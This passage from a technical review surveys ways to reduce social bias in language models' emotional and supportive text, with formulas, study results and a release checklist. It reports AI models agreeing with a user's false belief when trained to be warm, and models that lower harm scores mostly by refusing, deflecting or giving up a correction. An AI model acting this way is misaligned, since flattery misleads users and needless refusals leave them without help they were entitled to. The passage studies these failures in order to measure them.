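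The researchers also forced models to begin their reasoning with a stereotype, such as the claim that chief executives need to be dominant. In 12% to 33% of cases, the models then wrote a word such as "wait" or "but", as if to reconsider. They usually still reached the biased conclusion, because each new step followed from the text already written.

To teach correction, the researchers fine-tuned models on biased answers paired with better ones. They then used preference training similar to DPO, but only on the part of the reasoning after the first biased step, so that the model would keep a sound beginning. Another term encouraged even progress across a batch of B examples:

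evenness = (sum of margins)² / (B × sum of squared margins)

A margin measures how far training has moved the model towards the better continuation. Four margins of 1 give 16/(4 × 4) = 1, while margins of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give 16/(4 × 16) = 0.25. The paper calls this measure "fairness", but it applies to training examples, not social groups.

After training, Llama's average rose to 81.4, and asking it to correct itself added another 0.1. Training therefore accounted for almost all of the improvement, and the second pass was hardly worth running. The exact size of the gain is doubtful, because the published averages for Llama match those for a trained Qwen model to one decimal place at three of the four training stages. BBQ, one of the eight tests, also supplied the 10,000 initial training examples. None of the tests involved emotional text.

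More specific instructions can make revision work better. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, each as a three-step procedure. In perspective taking, for example, the model adopts the viewpoint of the stereotyped person, imagines that person's thoughts and feelings, and uses them in its answer. The researchers put these procedures in the prompt, trained models on examples of them, or had models apply them to a first draft. Revision, with or without training, gave the best average results on five stereotype benchmarks for all three models tested.

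In free text, the lowest harm scores came with a serious fault. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B complete 50 sentences from HONEST, a test for hurtful completions. GPT-5.5 scored the completions from 0 to 6 for harm, and from 0 to 2 each for refusal and respectful specificity.

| Method | Harm | Refusal or deflection | Respectful specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| Procedures in the prompt | 0.08 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
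| Training | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| Revision | 0.76 | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| Training and revision | 0.10 | 1.94 | 0.14 |

Harm fell by about 90% only where the model almost always refused or deflected. Training alone reduced harm by a fifth and barely affected the other scores. Tests of self-revision therefore need to count refusals and vague replies, as tests of steering do.

### Choosing among several outputs

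A program can also generate several drafts and choose among them by score. *BiasFilter* (2025) describes a version that builds the text in segments, samples several continuations for each, and discards those that a fairness reward model scores low. The method works with hosted models because it needs only their text. The paper reports less bias without a loss of quality, but when Feng, Zhao and colleagues added the filter to their trained Qwen model, the model's average score fell from 81.7 to 78.6.

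Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, applied the idea to single words. A judge scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for fairness and fluency, and the program combines the two:

score = α × fairness + (1 − α) × fluency

With α, the weight on fairness, set to 0.5, a candidate that scores 0.9 for fairness and 0.5 for fluency gets 0.70, while one that scores 0.7 and 0.8 gets 0.75 and is chosen. A high enough α would favour the first. In other versions, the judge explains what is wrong with a word and the model replaces it, or the model checks its own word against a list of principles. On 200 English and Urdu sentences with a missing word, the version with the judge's explanation worked best, raising average fairness by up to 0.40. The same judge guided the choices and scored the results, so another scorer might find a smaller improvement.

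Checking every word in a long reply is slow. Raheem therefore first asks the model whether the next word could reinforce a stereotype and corrects the word only if the answer is yes. The average number of times the model has to run per word is:

2 + share of words flagged × extra runs for each correction

GPT-4o-mini flagged 13% of words, while Gemma 3 flagged 95%. If each correction took two extra runs, the averages would be 2.26 and 3.90 runs, not counting the judge's computation.

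For emotional text, the greater difficulty is that judging each text on its own cannot reveal a gap between groups. Always rejecting "she cried" would create a new bias, and always accepting it would leave the old one in place.

A better rule would choose the draft closest to a target that is the same for every group, such as a warmth of 4 out of 5 for supportive replies. Always choosing the warmest draft would not close the gap if drafts for men ranged from 2 to 4 and those for women from 3 to 5, because the chosen drafts would score 4 and 5. The target rule would work only if the scorer were equally accurate for both groups and each group had at least one draft close to the target.

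### Changing token probabilities

With access to the probabilities, a program can reduce a bias before the model writes the word. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) introduced a method that runs the model twice at every step, once with the normal prompt and once with a prompt that encourages the unwanted behaviour. Tokens that become more probable under the biased prompt are the suspects:

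Δ(token) = P(token | normal prompt) − P(token | biased prompt)

new P(token) = P(token | normal prompt) × a / total

- a = 1 if Δ is zero or positive, and a = e^(λΔ) if Δ is negative.
- λ controls how strongly the method suppresses suspect tokens.
- The total is the sum of the adjusted values for all tokens, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a story continues "After the argument, she", only three tokens are possible, and λ is 10. The probabilities here are invented:

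| Token | Normal | Biased | Δ | a | Normal × a | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cried | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 0.12 |
| shouted | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.53 |
| left | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.35 |

The woman now cries 12% of the time instead of 50%, but applying the same method to the man's version can reverse the gap between them. Suppose his normal probabilities are 0.20 for "cried", 0.50 for "shouted" and 0.30 for "left", and the biased prompt raises only "shouted", to 0.70. The method then suppresses "shouted", which raises "cried" to 35%. The man is now 23 percentage points more likely to cry than the woman, whereas she was 30 points more likely to cry before the correction. With λ at 5, the figures would be 27% for her and 29% for him. This setting has to be tuned on the gap, because the reversal can't be seen in one group's probabilities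 alone.

Later methods find suspect tokens differently. *Expert-Guided Extinction of Toxic Tokens for Debiased Generation* (2024) replaces the biased prompt with a separately trained model that favours biased words. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) changes the identity words in the prompt and ranks candidate tokens partly by how much the model's behaviour changes. *COFT* (2026) describes another decoding method based on counterfactual versions, tested on six bias benchmarks.

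Comparing counterfactual versions is closer to the aim of equal emotion because the program takes both groups into account at every step. As with fairness penalties in training, the deployer would have to switch the rule off where the group matters.

No one appears to have tested a decoding method from 2025 or 2026 on gaps in sentiment or attributed emotion. Most users of hosted models also cannot use these methods, because they require the probabilities of many candidate tokens under at least two prompts.

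### What a deployer can do without the weights

The most dependable step for stories is to have the program, not the model, choose the emotion. If the situation and the user's request leave the emotion open, the program can pick one at random from a suitable list and put it in the prompt. The deployer would still have to check that the model uses that emotion and does not give men and women stereotyped motives.

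A supportive reply has to respond to what the user feels, so choosing its emotion at random would make no sense. The prompt should instead describe the fault to avoid. "Do not connect the user's distress with their identity unless they do" gives a model more guidance than "be unbiased", although nobody appears to have compared the two. If a second pass is practical, it should check the draft for the same fault and change nothing if the fault is absent.

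Before adopting any one of these measures, the deployer should run the bias test with and without it on the same counterfactual pairs. A control prompt of similar length can show whether the added length alone reduces bias. Sivakumar and colleagues added irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" and found that bias stayed near its original level, so length alone did not explain why their stronger prompts worked. For a supportive chatbot, a second control could ask only for a warmer tone, to check whether the fairness wording reduces bias any further.

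The two groups' scores must then appear side by side, because a better average can hide how each group fared. Raj and colleagues had Llama complete phrases such as "The woman was thought of as". They used a classifier to count the continuations that portrayed the person negatively, which measures respect rather than emotion.

| Person described | No correction | Procedures in the prompt | Revision |
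|---|---|---|---|
| Black person | 34.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| White person | 11.8% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| Woman | 3.4% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Man | 6.0% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| Gay person | 34.2% | 2.6% | 16.2% |
| Straight person | 36.0% | 17.6% | 18.4% |
| Average of all six | 20.9% | 6.6% | 13.1% |
| Average gap within the three pairs | 8.9 points | 9.0 points | 3.3 points |

Putting the procedures in the prompt cut negative portrayals by two-thirds, but the average gap did not shrink. The stable average is misleading because the gap between Black and white people reversed, and a gap of 15 points opened between gay and straight people, who had started almost level. Revision narrowed the average gap, mainly by improving the portrayal of Black people, but it made negative portrayals of both women and men at least twice as common.

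A prompt that makes every reply effusive can also hide a gap by pushing all scores to the top of the scale, so people should compare some matched replies directly.

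## Comparing the methods and checking for side effects

Most of the studies described so far tested only a few methods, and each used its own models and scores, so their results are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues built BiasFreeBench to compare eight methods on the same tests. They used GPT-4o-mini and six open models with seven or eight billion weights each. The tests contain questions and conversations about social groups but no condolence letters or stories, so they provide only indirect evidence about emotional text.

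### Eight methods on the same tests

Four of the methods need only prompts:

- Warning: a sentence after the question tells the model to beware of a certain kind of bias.
- Revision: a second request tells the model to recheck its answer and remove any bias.
- Rewritten prompt: the model rewrites the prompt so that it is less likely to produce a biased answer, then answers the new version in a fresh session.
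- Step-by-step reasoning: the model reasons about how to avoid the bias before it answers.

The other four methods change the model's weights. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used 8,497 examples from StereoSet with anti-stereotyped continuations. For example, the model learned to follow a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work with a description of a young woman. DPO also used the stereotyped continuation, which in this example describes an older white man, as the rejected answer. The third method was the task vector, and the fourth was Safe RLHF, which is reinforcement learning with separate scores for helpfulness and harm.

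One test set was 15,678 BBQ questions whose text does not reveal the answer, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user is productive. The other, FairMT-Bench, has 10,195 conversations of five turns each, and only the last reply counts. On BBQ, the score is:

bias-free score = (anti-stereotyped answers + "unknown" answers) / all answers

"Unknown" covers "cannot tell", refusals and answers that choose both people. In the conversations, any reply the judges did not consider biased counts as bias-free, including refusals.

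The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The fourth column, calculated from the published rates, gives the stereotyped share of all answers other than "unknown".

| Method | Bias-free score, BBQ | "Unknown" answers, BBQ | Stereotyped share of other answers, BBQ | Bias-free score, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 24.6% | 63% | 76.8% |
| Warning | 52.6% | 22.1% | 61% | 89.2% |
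| Revision | 82.7% | 66.2% | 51% | 83.0% |
| Rewritten prompt | 95.5% | 93.2% | 65% | 78.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 82.8% | 70.3% | 58% | 94.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.1% | 12.8% | 55% | 82.1% |
| DPO | 58.6% | 37.3% | 66% | 82.5% |
| Task vector | 82.8% | 72.4% | 62% | 80.6% |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1% | 16.3% | 64% | 88.7% |

Step-by-step reasoning scored best for five of the seven models on BBQ and for all seven in the conversations. The researchers conclude that prompting generally works better than training.

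However, the fourth column shows changes in stereotyping that the scores don't reflect. The rewritten prompt raised Llama's score from 52% to 96% almost entirely by making it answer "unknown". When the model still chose a person, it followed the stereotype slightly more often than before. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the stereotyped share of these answers from 63% to 55%, but the score didn't reflect this improvement because the tuned model also answered "unknown" half as often.

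"Unknown" is the correct answer to these BBQ questions, so a method that produces more "unknown" answers does what the test requires. In a supportive chatbot, however, a refusal is a failure. Suppose that of 100 replies to grieving users, 5 are biased, 60 are refusals and 35 are useful. The bias-free score would be 95%, but only 35 of the replies would help.

The rewritten prompt was also less useful in long conversations, where it raised Llama's score by only two points. In 3.8% of cases, the reply no longer fitted the original question. On BBQ, Llama also used 6.9 million tokens with rewriting, compared with 2.2 million with step-by-step reasoning and 1.2 million with the warning.

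### Why another comparison favoured fine-tuning

In the caption tests by Herbert and colleagues, fine-tuning performed best and prompting did not help. That ranking and the one from BiasFreeBench can both be correct.

A model prompted to be more cautious can safely answer "cannot tell" on BBQ, but the caption task had no such option. The training data also differed. Herbert and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of captions. Xu and colleagues trained on short continuations and tested on questions and conversations, so their models had to apply what they had learned to a different task.

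The measures also reward different behaviour. Herbert and colleagues looked only for differences between men and women, while the bias-free score does not compare groups. The caption study is weak evidence for fine-tuning, for the reasons given earlier.

Developers therefore have more reason to try fine-tuning than BiasFreeBench suggests if they can write matched examples of the product's own task, and less reason if they have only a stereotype dataset.

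### Spillover to other groups

Correcting one bias can change another, which is known as spillover. Chand and colleagues measured it in ten models with one to seven billion weights. They aimed each of four methods at gender, race, religion or profession, and then tested every corrected model on all four. The methods were a debiasing prompt, the BiasEdit weight editor, and the removal of a bias direction from either one layer or the last five. The main measure combines the two StereoSet scores:

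combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72.

The combined score improved significantly for the targeted attribute in only 20.6% of cases and got significantly worse for the other attributes in 31.5%. Corrections aimed at race lowered the average score by 1.7 points on race and by 3.2 points on profession.

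Some of this damage is lost language ability rather than new bias. If the model in the example kept its stereotype score of 60 but its language score fell to 80, its combined score would drop to 64. The 31.5% therefore overstates how often one bias was exchanged for another.

Corrections aimed at other types of bias had their largest effects, both good and bad, on religious bias. The researchers suggest that models represent religion together with gender, ethnicity and occupation. But the religion test had only 78 examples, so one changed answer moved the stereotype score by 1.3 points.

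Spillover can also help. In BiasFreeBench, DPO trained only on gender examples did about as well as DPO trained on every kind of bias. Developers can't predict whether spillover will help or harm, so after correcting for gender in stories about grief, they should also test for bias involving religion, race and age. They should test combinations of these traits too. Chand and colleagues cite work by Kearns and others showing that fairness to separate groups does not guarantee fairness to people who belong to several, such as older Muslim women.

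### Lost ability and over-correction

Task vectors did the most damage to general ability in BiasFreeBench. On questions about causes and effects, where guessing would give 50%, Llama's accuracy fell from 94% to 60% and Mistral's from 95% to 61%. DPO and supervised fine-tuning changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points on any model. A model that can't connect causes with effects is likely to misunderstand why someone is upset, even if it treats different groups fairly.

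In the tests by Chand and colleagues, smaller models generally lost more language ability than larger ones.

A correction can also make a model favor anti-stereotyped answers. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to revise its BBQ answers, its bias-free score rose from 47% to 79%. The published rates also show that, among answers that chose a person, the stereotyped share fell from 66% to 37%, so the model now chose the anti-stereotyped answer more often. This shift does not show in the bias-free score, which counts every anti-stereotyped answer as a success.

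A test of emotional text should report the direction of the gap between groups as well as its size. If the share of men shown as angry goes from 20 percentage points above that of women to 12 points below it, the gap has shrunk by eight points but reversed.

### Blander text and missing characters

Correcting a reply for bias can also remove useful content. In one BiasFreeBench conversation, the user claimed that pansexual people were responsible for most incidents of a certain kind, and the model replied that this was inaccurate. When the researchers prompted it to recheck its answer for bias, it replied that it lacked the context to explain why the incidents involved a particular group. The revised reply sounds neutral but no longer disputes the false claim.

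Neutral wording can also hide an imbalance in who appears in stories. In *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), six models completed 23,800 very short stories about talking animals whose gender the prompt left open. The study compared the pronouns in these stories with those in 1,327 stories from a survey of people.

| Writer | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral pronoun or animal name only |
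|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |

When the models gave an animal a gender, it was masculine 95% of the time, compared with about 75% in the human stories. The comparison is slightly unfair because the people wrote only about a trip to a river, while the models also wrote about a farm, a kitchen and a store. But even in the river stories, only 2.8% of the models' characters were feminine.

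Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models towards neutral wording to counter gender bias. Their study did not compare models before and after such training, so this explanation is unproven. It also measured pronouns rather than feelings.

Still, the result shows a weakness in tests that compare only the emotions of men and women. Suppose a model writes 100 stories with 40 male characters, two female ones and 58 of no stated gender, and half of each group is angry. The gap in anger is zero, even though the stories contain 20 angry men and only one angry woman. A developer should report how many characters of each group appear, as well as what they feel.

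Nobody appears to have measured directly whether debiasing makes the emotions in a model's writing blander. One way to check is to calculate the effective number of emotions before and after the correction:

effective number of emotions = 1 / sum of (share of each emotion)²

If a model uses anger, sadness, fear and relief equally often, the result is 1/(4 × 0.25²) = 4. If it calls 85% of characters "upset" and gives three other emotions 5% each, the result is 1/(0.85² + 3 × 0.05²) ≈ 1.4. Both models could treat men and women identically, but the second would write much duller stories.

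Finkley and colleagues argue that making neutrality the default for gender, race or sexuality can erase people. They recommend spreading identities more evenly among characters instead of suppressing any mention of them. A writing tool could do this by choosing a character's gender at random when the user has not specified one.

Making replies to users too neutral can remove differences that the situation justifies. In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, telling a model to be unbiased usually made it worse at recognizing real differences between groups. A developer can measure the same loss in its own product's text. For example, if 90 of 100 replies about a funeral at a mosque took account of the burial being the next day, and only 60 do so after a correction, the correction has made the service worse for Muslim users.

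### Warmer replies with more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*). This matters here because making every reply warmer is an obvious remedy when one group receives less empathy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning, and fine-tuned five models on them. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions about general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

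The warm models made more mistakes on all four, and the increase was largest for medicine, at 8.6 percentage points. The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. The table gives the average increase in errors from several separate analyses.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
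| The question and an expression of deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 points |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model explained that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offered sympathy and agreed that it is flat.

Warmth is a likely cause of the drop in accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models gave shorter replies, but this explained little of the difference. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would mostly not have revealed the problem, since only the smallest model did noticeably worse on either. Asking for warmth in the system prompt produced similar but smaller and less consistent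 losses.

The study did not compare social groups, but its findings matter for closing an empathy gap. Suppose replies average 4 out of 5 for warmth when the user is a woman and 3 when the user is a man. Training the model to be warmer to everyone might close the gap but give sad users of both genders more wrong answers. Making it warmer only to men could close the gap but make its answers to men less accurate than its answers to women.

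Warmth and accuracy may still be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both in training, or using examples of kind but honest disagreement from skilled therapists, though they tested neither. For example, a grieving user who believes that doubling a dose of sleeping pills is safe needs a gentle reply that corrects the belief.

### Associations behind neutral answers

Models that answer direct questions neutrally and pass ordinary bias tests can still associate groups with stereotypes. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025) showed this by introducing a word-association test much like the one for personas described earlier. A model might have to put "Julia" or "Ben" beside "home", for example. The models' associations also correlated with bias in their decisions.

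The amount of reasoning a model does can also reveal a stereotyped association. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted a psychological test in which people usually sort words faster when the pairings are familiar. The researchers told five models to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the other way round, and counted the tokens each model used for reasoning. In the paper's example, sorting "Steve" took 64 tokens under the stereotyped rule and 192 under the reversed one.

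Four of the five models used more tokens for the counter-stereotyped pairings in most tests. The increase for OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 53%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on gender and race, and its reasoning often included discussion of whether the task was biased.

Refusals also revealed a difference that a total count would hide. Almost all of them came in the tests that paired European American or African American names with pleasant or unpleasant words. The researchers compared how refusals divided between the two rules:

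| Model | Requests refused | Share of refusals under the stereotyped rule | Share under the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5.9% | 15% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.3% | 84% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18.7% | 54% | 46% |

o3-mini refused least often of these three, but its refusals mostly blocked pairings that contradicted the stereotype. A developer of a story tool should therefore count refusals separately for each combination of group and emotion. A model that wrote about a joyful white family but refused to write about a joyful Black one would show no bias in the stories it completed.

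Lee and Lai do not show that more reasoning makes replies worse. All five models also needed more tokens to pair insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones, so the measure detects any unfamiliar pairing, not only prejudice. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) found that reasoning reduced implicit bias, but only in some cases.

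A developer could repeatedly prompt a model for a scene in which one person shouts and another cries, and let the model choose both names. If the person who cries is nearly always a woman, the model still associates crying with women, even if it gives balanced answers when the prompt specifies the gender.

### A release checklist

A developer should run these checks on the finished product, with the model version, system prompt and decoding settings that users will get:

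1. Compare the corrected product with the uncorrected one on the same counterfactual pairs, using the limits in the written standard.
2. Repeat the comparison for every group the standard covers and for the most important combinations, including those that the correction did not target.
3. Report which group is favoured in each comparison. If the direction has reversed, weaken the correction.
4. Count refusals, changes of subject and vague replies for each group, and treat them as failures wherever the user needed help.
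5. Count how many characters of each group appear in stories, and calculate the effective number of emotions for each group.
6. Test situations where the group should matter, such as religious funerals and reports of racist abuse.
7. Test general ability, then ask factual and medical questions in messages that express sadness and contain a mistaken belief. Compare the error rates between groups.
8. Let the model choose who feels what in some stories, to check for associations that direct questions miss.
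9. Have members of the affected groups read matched replies without knowing which version of the product wrote them.
10. Decide before testing which failures will block release. Keep the previous version available, and repeat the checks whenever the model, the prompt or the safety filters change.

### The methods side by side

| Stage and method | Access needed | Best evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
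| Data: swapped copies of training text | Training data and the means to retrain | Less stereotyping in small models; no test on emotional text | Absurd or ungrammatical swaps |
| Objective: sentiment penalty | Control of training | Huang and colleagues: smaller sentiment gaps, partly confirmed by human ratings | Text that ignores the prompt |
| Supervised fine-tuning on matched pairs | Weights, or a provider's tuning service | Herbert and colleagues: a direct but weak test of emotion attribution | New bias from a small or uneven set |
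| Preference training | Weights, or a provider's tuning service | Eloundou and colleagues: fewer gender stereotypes in chat; Demir and colleagues: wider gaps | Biased raters or reward models |
| Editing weights | Weights | BiasUnlearn: near-neutral stereotype scores with little lost language ability | Lost ability, spillover and reversal |
| Steering activations | Weights and extra code at run time | FairSteer: large gains on BBQ, small changes in open text | Vague answers and weakened emotion |
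| Prompting, reasoning and revision | Any model | BiasFreeBench: reasoning scored best in conversations for all seven models | Refusals that look like fairness |
| Choosing among drafts | Any model, plus a scorer | Higher fairness scores from judges; no test of gaps in emotion | Bias in the scorer |
| Changing token probabilities | Probabilities of many candidate tokens | Tests of toxicity and stereotypes; none of attributed emotion | A gap that reverses |
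| Choosing a character's emotion by program | Any model | No published test, but the program controls the mix directly | Stereotyped motives behind equal emotions |
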